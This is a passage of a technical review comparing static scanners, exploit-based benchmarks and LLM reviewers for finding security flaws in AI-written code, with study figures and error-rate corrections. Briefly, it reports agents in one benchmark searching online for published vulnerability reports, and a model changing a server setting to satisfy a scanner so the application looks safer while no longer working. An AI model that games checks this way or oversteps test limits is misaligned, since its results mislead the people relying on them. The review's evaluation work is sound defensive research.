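Other scans have produced much higher figures. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, gave 81 Python prompts to seven coding tools and found at least one vulnerability in 73% to 90% of the programs, depending on the tool. The tools, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3, are now old. The prompts describe situations in which serious flaws are likely. They derive from a 2021 study of GitHub Copilot that found flaws in about 40% of programs.

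The study covered 12 flaw types. CodeQL found no instance of six of them, three of which its queries didn't cover, so GPT-4o checked for those six, with an instruction to report only what it was confident about. GPT-4o supplied 436 of the 995 reported vulnerabilities.

SQL injection was one of the six. CodeQL reported none in the 567 programs, while GPT-4o reported 51. CodeQL may have missed real flaws, or GPT-4o may have flagged queries that no untrusted data reaches. GPT-4o was also one of the seven tools under test, so it was checking some of its own programs.

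The most common finding was exposure of sensitive information, with 381 instances, 69% of them from programs that switched on Flask's debug mode. That mode is dangerous on a public server, where it can let a visitor run code, but it is ordinary on a developer's own machine. A scanner that didn't check for debug mode would have reported about a quarter fewer vulnerabilities in the same programs.

### Two scanners on the same code

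The choice of scanner can change whether an instruction to write secure code appears to help. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) had ten models write C and C++ code as ordinary assistants and then as assistants told to write securely. With the security instruction, the number of distinct flaw types that CodeQL found fell from 37 to 29, while the number found by Snyk Code, a commercial scanner, rose from 10 to 12. Counting types is a crude measure, since it ignores how often each one occurs.

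*PurpCode* (2025) compared CodeQL with Amazon's CodeGuru on model-written code and judged that CodeGuru found more of the serious flaws. In one program, CodeGuru reported that an attacker could exhaust the machine's resources. CodeQL missed this flaw and reported a minor problem with a variable.

The choice of tasks also affects how many alerts a scan produces. *RiskyPy* (2026), a set of 73 Python tasks for testing defences, includes only tasks for which Bandit or Semgrep had flagged a model's solution, according to *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026). Scans of RiskyPy solutions will therefore turn up many alerts, and the alert rate is weak evidence about model-written code in general.

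### Correcting for the scanner's mistakes

If someone knows how often a scanner errs, they can estimate the true rate of flawed programs from the observed rate of flagged ones. The calculation needs the scanner's sensitivity, or recall, and its specificity (the share of sound programs that it leaves alone, or one minus the false-positive rate). Flagged programs are either flawed ones that the scanner caught or sound ones that it flagged by mistake, so

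observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

If the scanner behind Veracode's 44% had a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9, the true rate would be (0.44 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.34 / 0.6, or about 0.57. The sensitivity and specificity here are assumptions, not measurements of Veracode's product. In a batch of 100 programs, 57 would be flawed, and the scanner would flag about 40 of them. It would also flag about 4 of the 43 sound programs, for a total of 44.

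Other assumptions give very different answers for the same observed 44%:

| | Specificity 1.0 | Specificity 0.9 | Specificity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.9 | 48.9% | 42.5% | 23.3% |
| Sensitivity 0.7 | 62.9% | 56.7% | 35.0% |
| Sensitivity 0.5 | 88.0% | 85.0% | 70.0% |

The observed rate can be too high or too low, depending on whether false alarms outnumber missed flaws. It also rules out some assumed error rates. If a scanner flagged 44% of a large batch, it could not have a sensitivity of 0.4 and a specificity of 0.9, because the true rate would then be 113%.

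The same check shows that a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9 can't both be right for every flaw type in Veracode's test. In October, the scanner flagged 87.4% of the programs written for the log injection tasks. With those values, it would flag at most 70%, even if every program were flawed. Either it catches nearly every log injection flaw or it flags a lot of sound logging code. Anyone who applies the correction should therefore do it separately for each flaw type.

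Comparisons over time also assume that the scanner's error rates stay the same. If they do, the fall from 44% to 38% between July and October corresponds to a larger fall in the true rate, from about 57% to 47%. But newer models might avoid the patterns that scanners recognise and still make mistakes that scanners miss. If sensitivity had dropped from 0.7 to 0.59 for that reason, the true rate would have stayed at 57%. There is no evidence that this happened, but the scan results alone can't rule it out.

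Borrowing error rates from another study is risky too. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) describes an early test of Copilot's code in which CodeQL found the targeted flaw in 18.46% of programs and manual review found it in 73.84%. If the manual review was right and CodeQL raised no false alarms, CodeQL's sensitivity was only 0.25. Someone who had assumed a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9 would have "corrected" the 18.46% to about 14%, further from the manual figure.

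A team can avoid relying on borrowed estimates of sensitivity and specificity by checking two random samples of its own programs by hand, one flagged and one unflagged. In the batch of 100, it would find that about 40 of the 44 flagged programs and 17 of the 56 unflagged ones are flawed, for a total of 57. Teams tend to skip the unflagged sample, but it matters more here, and it has to be fairly large. If 15 of 50 unflagged programs turn out to be flawed, the true share among unflagged programs could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%.

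### Attacking the running program

Some benchmarks attack the generated code instead of scanning it. For `find_user`, such a benchmark would send `0 OR 1=1` and fail the function if it returned the whole table. It would also send an ordinary user number and check that the right user came back, because a function that always returns nothing would pass the first test.

*MACGen* (2026) describes two benchmarks that work this way. CWEval gives the model small tasks, each with tests that check whether the code works and tests that try to trigger one particular flaw. BaxBench has the model write a complete backend application, the part of a web service that runs on the server. It tests the application through its public interface, then runs expert-written exploits against it.

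Santos de Moura and colleagues ran CWEval's 119 tasks on 32 models from seven families, with 100 attempts per task, producing 380,800 programs. In every family, the newest models wrote more code that both worked and passed the security tests than the oldest did. Every family still produced some code that worked but was insecure. The newest proprietary models were also worse at avoiding some memory and integer errors that their predecessors had handled.

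These results are more hopeful than Veracode's average, which was nearly flat up to July. Both can be true, because Santos de Moura and colleagues compare each family with its own earlier releases, while Veracode averages whichever models it tests in a round. CWEval also covers 31 flaw types. Most models still fail CWEval's attacks for log injection, so Veracode's low pass rate for that flaw is probably not just the result of a strict scanner.

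Complete applications remain harder to get right. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) includes a recent BaxBench run in which a model was given 28 scenarios to build with FastAPI, a Python web framework, and wasn't reminded about security. It produced 26 working applications, and 17 of them (65%) withstood the exploits. The security tests didn't all finish in 5 of the 28 scenarios.

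Newer benchmarks widen the range of tasks. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026) presents 98 scenarios from Alibaba's production code, covering 22 flaw types in five languages. Security experts wrote the attacks, and a language model judges cases that fixed tests can't settle. *RiskyPy* describes AutoBaxBuilder, which generates new backend tasks and exploits for them. New tasks are useful because models eventually master a fixed set.

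A successful exploit is much stronger evidence than an alert, since someone can rerun it and watch the program misbehave. But a program that passes has resisted only the attacks in the benchmark. In terms of the correction, these benchmarks have a specificity close to 1 and an unknown sensitivity, so their failure rates are best read as minimums.

#### Scanner alerts beside exploit results

Lunghi and colleagues compared scanner alerts with security test results on the same model-written code, using SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 Python tasks that come with security tests. Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but failed those tests. Many of the weaknesses in this benchmark have no telltale pattern in the code. At 5.6% sensitivity, an alert would be evidence of a flaw only if the scanner flagged fewer than 5.6% of secure programs, which means a specificity above 94.4%.

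On BaxBench, Lunghi and colleagues found a Semgrep alert that conflicted with the task. The specification requires the server to accept connections from outside its container, but a Semgrep rule flags that setting. If the model changes the setting to satisfy the rule, nobody can reach the server. The exploits fail, so the application looks safer even though it no longer works. Tests of ordinary behaviour catch this, which is another reason to run them alongside the attacks.

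In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python samples from three security datasets. The tools reported nothing in 654 of them. A small language model then searched those 654 samples for possible flaws and identified candidates in 235. The same model wrote exploits for the candidates and ran them in isolated containers. These runs gave at least partial evidence of a working exploit in 95 samples, or 14.5% of the 654.

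The true share could be higher, because nobody attacked the other 419 clean samples. It could also be lower, because a model that reports a possible flaw and then writes the test for it may confirm its own mistake. The samples came from collections of risky code, so the percentage doesn't apply to ordinary projects. Neither scanner had flagged several of the flaw types that the exploits often confirmed, such as predictable random numbers and password hashes that are too quick to compute.

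### Twelve applications with no findings

In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) tested coding agents on a larger job than completing a function. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each built the same web application three times in FastAPI and three times in Next.js, a JavaScript framework, for 12 sessions in total. In six successive prompts, the researchers requested logins, file uploads, search, an administrator's area, signed messages from another service, and settings for public use. The prompts specified the features but left most of the security choices to the agent.

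Bandit, Semgrep with four sets of security rules, and two tools that check for vulnerable dependencies found nothing in any of the 12 applications. Ong and Vikati then ran 33 scripted tests against the finished applications. None of the 12 limited how often someone could try to log in, so an attacker could keep guessing passwords. None set security headers, such as the one that tells a browser not to display the site inside another page. Only 3 rejected very weak passwords.

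The clean scan didn't reveal that these protections were missing, because a pattern rule can only match code that is present. Every line of a login function can be correct even if the function doesn't limit attempts. The prompts hadn't specified a limit, and some companies add limits and headers in a separate server in front of the application, so the team has to decide whether their absence from the code is a problem.

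Some applications also broke requirements that the prompts did state. The upload prompt allowed only CSV and JSON files, but in two of three Next.js sessions Claude Code's application accepted a Windows program. Across the Next.js sessions, the applications passed between 56% and 92% of the 25 tests of stated requirements. In one Python session, Codex wrote its own code for login tokens, which compared signatures in a way that could in theory leak them through timing. The scanners had passed all of this code. CodeQL, which wasn't among them, might have caught some of these mistakes, though no general rule could specify which file types this application should accept.

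Zero findings in these 12 sessions meant the code matched none of the scanners' rules and used no dependency that the audits listed as vulnerable. To check for other problems, a team has to write down what the application must do and turn each requirement into a test. Ong and Vikati's tests are short scripts that either pass or fail. One makes 20 failed login attempts in quick succession and passes only if the application starts to refuse or delay them.

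## Comparing scanners and LLM reviewers on known flaws

Researchers compare scanners with LLM reviewers by running both on code whose flaws they already know. In most tests, LLM reviewers found more of the flaws, but results on false alerts were mixed. The scanners usually ran with their standard rules and the models are now old, so the figures probably understate what a well-configured scanner or a current model could do.

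### The earlier record of static analysers

Static analysers missed many real flaws long before anyone compared them with language models. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (Gnieciak and Szandala, 2025) cites one of the better results, in which a single analyser flagged vulnerabilities in about half of the code changes that contributed to them.

Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) report much worse results in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*. They ran CodeQL, Infer and Semgrep on 20,000 snapshots, dated 2016 to 2025, of C and C++ code from 1,116 open-source projects. Half the snapshots contain a known vulnerability, and the rest are repaired code. They counted any alert in the files that the repair changed as a detection.

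| Tool | Vulnerable snapshots flagged | Repaired snapshots flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 release | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| CodeQL, 2024 release | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer, 2021 release | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Infer, 2024 release | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer, 2026 release | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |

CodeQL's 2026 release flagged three times as many vulnerable snapshots as the 2021 release, but also three times as many repaired ones, so an alert from it was no evidence that the known flaw was still there. Only the 2024 release of Infer flagged vulnerable code clearly more often than repaired code, and the 2026 release no longer did. One generic rule produced 63% of the Semgrep findings that counted.

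Many of the apparent hits had nothing to do with the flaw. In HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic between servers, CodeQL's 2021 release got credit for finding a 2019 flaw because it raised alerts in one file, although the repair was in another. Tang and colleagues examined 39 CodeQL findings behind the largest drops in score, and only 6 touched a line that the repair had changed. Those cases aren't typical, but they suggest that CodeQL recognised fewer than 21% of these flaws. The test may also count a correct alert as false, because a repaired file can contain another real flaw.

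Upgrading an analyser can lose detections as well as add them. Tang and colleagues cite a test of 114 CodeQL versions on 3,993 public vulnerabilities, in which CodeQL stopped detecting 21 of them after a version change. A team that upgrades should rerun the tool on flaws that the old version detected.

Scanners did better on code from a GPT model in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026). The researchers checked each sample by hand for one type of flaw and found 39% vulnerable. CodeQL caught 34% of the vulnerable samples with a precision of 67%, and Semgrep caught 54% with a precision of 52%. Random flagging would have had a precision of 39%, so both scanners did better than chance.

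### Ten small C# projects

In August 2025, Gnieciak and Szandala compared three scanners with three language models on ten C# projects containing 63 flaws, such as SQL injection, hard-coded secrets, weak encryption and outdated dependencies. The scanners were CodeQL, SonarQube (a widely used analyser of code quality and security) and Snyk Code, all run with default settings. Snyk Code uses machine learning, so it isn't purely rule-based. Each model received a whole project in one prompt and returned a list of findings.

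| | Average precision | Average recall | Average F1 | Real alerts, all projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SonarQube | 56.7% | 18.7% | 0.260 | 13 of 15 |
| CodeQL | 62.5% | 28.4% | 0.386 | 21 of 26 |
| Snyk Code | 68.6% | 52.3% | 0.546 | 42 of 57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.7% | 87.7% | 0.797 | 55 of 74 |
| Mistral Large | 78.3% | 78.3% | 0.753 | 48 of 61 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 72.3% | 84.7% | 0.750 | 52 of 70 |

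The per-project averages understate the scanners' precision. SonarQube raised no alerts on four of the ten projects, and the study scores its precision there as zero. Of its 15 alerts, 13 were real, a precision of 87%. Pooled across all projects, CodeQL's precision is 81%, against 74% to 79% for the models. Snyk Code gains most from pooling, with its F1 rising to 0.70, not far below the models' 0.77 to 0.80.

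The models had higher recall than the two rule-based scanners no matter how the results were counted. GPT-4.1 found 55 of the 63 flaws, while CodeQL found 21 and SonarQube 13.

Several features of the test helped the models. The largest project has only 5,317 characters, so a model could read all of it at once. The prompt named every type of flaw that the study lists. Findings also didn't need correct line numbers to count, because all three models named the right file but the wrong lines every time. A developer would have to search the file for each reported flaw. In some false alerts, the models called a library obsolete when the project was using its latest version, probably because that version came out after the models were trained.

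The projects also have unusually many flaws, about one per 670 characters, which raises every tool's precision. GPT-4.1 produced 19 false alerts in about 42,000 characters of code, and CodeQL produced 5. At those rates, a project of 10 million characters would get about 4,500 false alerts from GPT-4.1 and 1,200 from CodeQL. The real numbers would probably be lower, since most code has fewer database calls and secrets than these projects.

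### 222 known flaws in large projects

Most real projects don't fit in a prompt. In January 2026, Li, Jiang and colleagues tested CodeQL and Semgrep alongside five research tools that use a model to search a whole code base (*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*).

Two of the five tools, RepoAudit and KNighter, ran on C and C++ code. RepoAudit has agents explore the paths that lead from a given starting point, and KNighter has a model write a new static checker from a past fix. The other three, IRIS, LLMDFA and INFERROI, ran on Java code. IRIS has a model supply CodeQL with sources and sinks, LLMDFA has a model trace the data, and INFERROI looks for resources, such as open files, that the code never releases. The models used were GPT-4, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

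The test set has 64 flaws from the Linux kernel and 158 from Java projects. A tool got credit only if it reported the vulnerable point in the code. The researchers selected 48 official CodeQL rules and 59 official Semgrep rules that matched the flaw types.

| Flaw type | Known flaws | LLM-based tools | CodeQL | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory leak (CWE-401), C | 40 | RepoAudit 22, KNighter 0 | 0 | 0 |
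| Use after free (CWE-416), C | 10 | RepoAudit 1, KNighter 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Null dereference (CWE-476), C | 14 | RepoAudit 4, KNighter 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22), Java | 51 | IRIS 19 | 16 | 6 |
| Command injection (CWE-78), Java | 13 | IRIS 6, LLMDFA 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79), Java | 29 | IRIS 7, LLMDFA 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Code injection (CWE-94), Java | 15 | IRIS 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Resource leak (CWE-772), Java | 50 | INFERROI 31 | 5 | No rules |

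CodeQL found 22 of the 158 Java flaws, or 14%, and none in the kernel. It did well only on path traversal, where an attacker reaches files outside the intended folder, and there it nearly matched IRIS.

Li and colleagues report an average recall of 21.09% for the LLM-based tools on C and C++. This figure represents neither tool well, because it pools RepoAudit, which found 27 of 64 flaws (42%), with KNighter, which found none, to give 27 of 128. The Java average has the same problem because it includes LLMDFA's recall of zero. That average is 33.82% in the paper's text and 32.70% in its summary of findings, and would be about 43% without LLMDFA.

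RepoAudit also had an advantage in reaching its 42%. It needs someone to specify its sources and sinks, and the researchers gave it the exact ones for the known flaws, while CodeQL and Semgrep had to rely on their built-in lists.

#### The kernel's own allocator

One memory leak shows how much those lists matter. In simplified form, the code looks like this:

```c
skb = dev_alloc_skb(size);   /* reserve memory for a network packet */
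if (failed)
    return -EIO;             /* leave without releasing that memory */
```

Each time the error occurs, the kernel leaks a little memory, and an attacker who can trigger the error repeatedly may be able to do so until none is left. To report the leak, an analyser needs a rule that identifies `dev_alloc_skb` as allocating memory. CodeQL missed the leak because its built-in rules cover standard allocation functions such as `malloc` and `calloc`, but not this kernel function.

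Li and colleagues attribute 62 of CodeQL's 64 misses in the kernel, and all 64 of Semgrep's, to such mismatches between a tool's list and the project's functions. KNighter found none of the flaws for the same reason, because the checkers it wrote looked for only a few release functions. RepoAudit also missed this leak, even with the right source and sink.

A team could describe the missing functions to CodeQL, but it would have to list the allocator, any functions that wrap it, and every function that releases the memory. Li and colleagues consider this hard to do across many projects. It's more reasonable for a team that works on one large code base, since a single description of `dev_alloc_skb` covers every driver that calls it. The study didn't test CodeQL with the kernel's allocators described, so CodeQL's result of zero reflects its default rules more than its underlying analysis.

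#### Checking 385 alerts by hand

The known flaws can't show how precise the tools are, because nobody has labelled the rest of the code. Li and colleagues therefore ran the tools on 24 actively maintained projects and checked up to ten alerts from each tool on each project. The checking took more than 150 hours.

| Tool | Alerts checked | Real | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepoAudit, C/C++ | 67 | 2 | 97.0% |
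| KNighter, C/C++ | 29 | 0 | 100% |
| CodeQL, C/C++ | 34 | 5 | 85.3% |
| Semgrep, C/C++ | 13 | 1 | 92.3% |
| IRIS, Java | 107 | 6 | 94.4% |
| LLMDFA, Java | 15 | 1 | 93.3% |
| INFERROI, Java | 30 | 2 | 93.3% |
| CodeQL, Java | 53 | 5 | 90.6% |
| Semgrep, Java | 37 | 0 | 100% |

These rates come from adding up the study's counts for each project. The study reports slightly higher averages for CodeQL on Java (94.3%) and for INFERROI (96.7%), which don't match its counts.

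Only 22 of the 385 alerts were real, so checking took nearly seven hours per real flaw. CodeQL was the most precise tool in this part of the study, the one closest to ordinary use, but only 10 of its 87 alerts, or about one in nine, were real. The five LLM-based tools together produced 11 real alerts out of 248.

However, ten alerts are a small sample for estimating a project's false positive rate. In gpac, a multimedia toolkit, CodeQL raised 6,345 alerts about null references, and 6 of the 10 checked (60%) were false. But at least 76% of all the alerts were false, because 4,827 of them arose where gpac's programmers routinely don't check the results of functions that never return null in practice.

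A team using IRIS would have had far more alerts to read than a team using CodeQL alone, an average of 233 per Java project compared with 9. On the known flaws, CodeQL and Semgrep found very little that the LLM-based tools had missed, at most three path traversal flaws.

The scanners were also much faster than the LLM-based tools. On average, Semgrep took 38 seconds per project and CodeQL took 21 minutes, while IRIS took 3.5 hours, RepoAudit 7.5 hours and LLMDFA 33 hours. On one project, RepoAudit sent its model more than 225 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The LLM-based tools were all too slow to run on every code change in these projects.

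### Four WordPress plugins

*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel et al., June 2026) tested newer models as agents with access to all the files. The test used four plugins for WordPress, the most common system for building websites. Each plugin had one known flaw that a visitor could exploit without logging in. The four flaws were a path traversal, an SQL injection, a stored cross-site scripting flaw and a remote code execution flaw. Two of the plugins have more than 300,000 lines of PHP.

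Semgrep's free edition, run with its rule sets for PHP, WordPress and general security, raised 19 alerts but found none of the four flaws, while the models found three. The free edition analyses only one function at a time, which may explain some of its misses, and Neef and colleagues say that better rules might have found more.

The models had many more chances than Semgrep did. Each of the six worked through every plugin with five prompts, three times over, which makes 90 attempts per plugin. The share of attempts that found the known flaw is a better guide to what a single review would do:

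| Model | Attempts that found the known flaw |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 48% |
| Codex GPT-5.4 | 47% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 37% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35% |

One pass by Claude over all four plugins would on average have found two or three of the flaws, and one by Qwen 3.5 would have found one or two. The two prompts, out of five, that told the model which type of flaw to look for did better overall. A team can do the same by asking about each common flaw type in turn, but it then has to pay for and read several reviews. Repeating a review also helps, because results can differ between runs. Gemini reached the same result in all three runs for 95% of prompt and plugin combinations, but the two Qwen models did so for only about half.

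No model found the cross-site scripting flaw in any of its attempts. The plugin escapes the visitor's text, neutralising characters that have a special meaning in a web page, but then edits the escaped text in a way that makes it dangerous again. The models that examined this code treated the text as safe because it had been escaped. The flaw also depends on a setting that is off by default, which may have led some models to skip the code.

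The study can't show how precise the models were, because Neef and colleagues checked only whether the known flaw was among the findings. The models reported more than 1,600 findings, up to 48 in a single report.

### When a scanner's output is the answer key

Some comparisons favour the scanner because they treat its alerts as the correct answers. In *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?*, Yohn, Flancher and colleagues (2026) tested agents based on three open models small enough to run on a gaming laptop. The agents never reproduced more than 25% of the alerts from the scanner Bandit. However, an agent's recall falls when it doesn't repeat Bandit's false alerts, and its precision falls when it finds a real flaw that Bandit missed.

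Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), who work for Snyk, used a similar design in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* without overclaiming. They scored Claude models against 44 findings from Snyk Code in ten small JavaScript projects, and they present the scores as measuring agreement with Snyk Code, not accuracy. The best configuration had an F1 of 0.754.

Two of the disagreements, both scored as model errors, show why the distinction matters. In one project, all 25 model runs reported an SQL injection in a function that only prints the query and never sends it to a database, so Snyk Code was right not to flag it. In another, all 25 runs reported a line that joins an `id` onto a `DELETE` query, much like line 8 of the Flask handler. Snyk Code did not flag that line, but Tal and colleagues think the flaw is probably real.

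Repeated runs gave some indication of which findings to trust. When a model reported something that Snyk Code had also found, it usually did so in all five runs (134 of 158 findings). Of the 161 findings that only the models reported, 80 appeared in only one of the five runs. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a finding is correct, though, as the harmless printing function shows.

In Santas Ciavatta, Bermejo Higuera and colleagues' *Integration of Large Language Models (LLMs) and Static Analysis* (2026), a Java scanner, FindSecBugs, also beat eight small or older language models in the scenario for business-critical software, which puts the most weight on finding flaws. The researchers tested them on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 artificial programs. They had picked FindSecBugs because it was the most accurate scanner on that same benchmark, so its lead may not carry over to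 other code.

### Default rules, small samples and training overlap

Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) reviewed 227 studies for *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* and found that researchers often use their own datasets, measures and ways of splitting the data. Averaging recall across studies would therefore be meaningless. It's more useful to ask which results would hold under a different test.

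Better rules might raise the scanners' low recall. One missing list explains nearly all of the misses in the kernel. The 64 kernel flaws come from one project with one set of allocators, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 64. The result applies to a team that runs CodeQL on such a project without customising it, as many teams probably do.

The WordPress result rests on very few flaws. The models and Semgrep disagreed on three, and the models were right on all three. If each side had been equally likely to be right on each flaw, one side would still have been right on all three a quarter of the time. The C# study has 63 flaws, but they come from ten tiny projects that the same two researchers prepared.

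Public reports of the flaws in a model's training data could inflate its results, because the model might recall a flaw instead of finding it. The WordPress flaws became public in September and October 2025. Neef and colleagues assume that the models' training data ends earlier that year but couldn't confirm it. In preliminary tests, some agents went online and found the vulnerability reports. The researchers then told the agents not to browse, which is a weaker safeguard than cutting off their access. They argue that leakage is unlikely because no model found the cross-site scripting flaw, the first of the four to become public, but a model could have seen reports of the others. Published flaws can also improve scanners' results, since people write rules in response to them.

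The models' lead in recall is still fairly credible, because it appears in C#, Java and PHP, with different models and scanners, but the size of the lead is much less certain. It is still unclear whether models or scanners are more precise. CodeQL was somewhat more precise than the models on the small C# projects and than the LLM-based tools on the large ones, but neither study tested models as capable as those in the WordPress study.

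### LLM reviewers in late 2026

Models have improved greatly since these tests. Anthropic reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic benchmark of real vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. In CyberGym's main task, the model receives a description of each flaw and must produce an input that triggers it, so the scores don't measure how often a model would find unknown flaws unaided.

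Models now also find new flaws in heavily tested software. *HoF-Bench* (2026) collects 95 public vulnerabilities that the security company AISLE credits to its AI systems, in projects such as OpenSSL, curl and the Apache web server. Developers had run static analysers and fuzzers on OpenSSL and curl for years. The collection covers 39 CWE types, and 31 of the 95 flaws involve more than one file. It contains only successes, so it can't show how many flaws the same systems missed.

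The largest public record comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with its Mythos model. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws found in open-source software. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts 37,966 entries, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed, 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. VulnCheck also traced 442 CVE numbers to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total.

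The 217 fixes are better evidence of how people handle the findings than of the model's accuracy. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) says that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 findings to maintainers, the people who look after each project. Most of the findings in the ledger had therefore not reached anyone who could fix them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of VulnCheck's figures, notes that the ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own software.

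Anthropic reports a true-positive rate of 94.2%, the share of checked findings that proved real. VulnCheck doubts the figure because it's unclear how Anthropic counts duplicates and withdrawn findings. VulnCheck also reports that curl's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service did not describe vulnerabilities. That still leaves 15 good reports, or 44%. The LLM-based tools that Li and colleagues tested managed 11 of 248, or 4%. The code and the checking differ, but the gap is so wide that those differences probably don't explain all of it.

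None of this late-2026 evidence includes a scanner run on the same code, so it can't show how many of the new findings CodeQL would also have reported. A team can make that comparison using its own past security repairs. For each repair, it would run its configured scanner once and a current model several times on the code from just before the fix, and count only the alerts that identify the repaired flaw. It should also check that those alerts disappear on the repaired version. Using private code, or repairs more recent than the model's training data, would avoid most overlap with that data.

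## What each kind of checker misses

Two checkers with the same recall can miss quite different flaws, because each method can detect only some kinds. The table shows which checker tends to catch each of seven common kinds. An endpoint is an address or function through which an application answers outside requests.

| Flaw | Tends to catch it | Why | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection across many files | Taint analysis | It searches every path that its library models cover | Paths through unmodelled calls, and sanitisers that don't work |
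| Hard-coded secrets | Pattern scanner | Many keys have a fixed format | Ordinary-looking passwords, which LLM reviewers often spot |
| Weak cryptography | Pattern scanner | Weak algorithms and settings have known names | Home-made schemes and missing protections |
| Memory errors | Fuzzer, or an analyser that tracks memory | A bad access often crashes the program | Code that the fuzzer's inputs never reach |
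| Race conditions | No general checker, though a test that controls timing can confirm a suspected race | The harm needs a particular order of events | Races that nobody suspects |
| Missing authorisation | LLM reviewer that examines each endpoint | The rest of the code suggests who should have access | Checks that look right but restrict nothing |
| Faulty business logic | LLM reviewer, or a test of a written requirement | Only the application's purpose shows what is wrong | Rules that neither the code nor a document states |

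Several studies cover the rows on injection and missing authorisation, but the row on cryptography is based mostly on how the tools work.

### A hundred flaws that scanners can find

In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) tested eight language models on 100 short programs, each with one known vulnerability. Thornton wrote 50 in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java, typically 15 to 60 lines long, and used static tools to confirm that each flaw was detectable: Bandit for Python, ESLint security plugins for JavaScript, and SpotBugs with FindSecBugs for Java. A model got credit if its answer contained one of the keywords listed for the flaw.

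On code without comments, the five commercial models detected from 89% (DeepSeek Chat) to 96% (Perplexity's Sonar Pro) of the flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 detected 95%. The three open models detected 53% to 72%, but they date from 2024, so the gap is weak evidence about current open models.

The commercial models kept missing a few patterns:

- Four of the five missed a login check that leaks secret data through the time it takes to run.
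- Three missed a race condition, in which the situation can change between a permission check and the action it permits.
- Three missed a Java program whose access rules are each correct but together leave a way round the check.
- Two missed a misuse of Java's cryptography library.

By contrast, the models found all the Java injection flaws. An injection flaw in a short program is usually visible in a line or two, but the timing leak depends on how long correct-looking code takes to run.

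Thornton then gave four of the commercial models hints from a scanner to verify, such as a possible SQL injection that Bandit had flagged on line 15. With hints, the models detected 96.9% of the flaws, compared with 92% to 94% before, and recovered 27 of 57 earlier misses (47%). Those misses came from runs in which comments falsely described the code as safe, though such comments had barely changed detection rates.

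Some of the gain may come from a second try. When Thornton ran each model twice, with and without the comments, and combined the results, the models recovered 20 of the 57 misses without hints. The figure of 57 is also hard to reproduce, because the four models' published detection rates imply only about 27 misses, or about 35 with the fifth commercial model included.

The trial favours static tools because it includes only flaws they can detect, which guarantees them full recall. This choice also makes hints look more useful than they would be in practice, because every program contained a real flaw. In an ordinary project, some hints would point to sound code. Thornton didn't measure false alarms, so there is no evidence from the trial of how often a model would accept a wrong hint.

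### Injection across files, secrets and cryptography

Programs of 60 lines are too short to show whether a reviewer can follow data through a large application. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) describes a test on 11 open-source Python web applications totalling more than 800,000 lines of code. The researchers asked Claude Code, running Sonnet 4, and Codex, running o4-mini, to find all flaws of one type at a time. They then checked all 445 findings by hand.

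| Flaw type | Claude Code: real findings | Codex: real findings |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 5% (2 of 38) | 0% (0 of 5) |
| Cross-site scripting | 16% (12 of 74) | 0% (0 of 28) |
| Server-side request forgery | 12% (8 of 65) | 35% (8 of 23) |
| Path traversal | 14% (5 of 36) | 47% (8 of 17) |
| Missing ownership check | 22% (13 of 59) | 0% (0 of 5) |
| Authentication bypass | 10% (6 of 58) | 14% (5 of 37) |
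| All | 14% (46 of 330) | 18% (21 of 115) |

In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes the server send requests to an address the attacker chose. A missing ownership check lets a user open someone else's record by changing the record number in the request. Semgrep calls these percentages true-positive rates, but they measure precision.

Claude Code did best on missing ownership checks, which involve no long data path, and worst on SQL injection. It often suggested parameterising queries that were already safe. It also had trouble tracing data from the server to code that runs in the browser, a common route for cross-site scripting.

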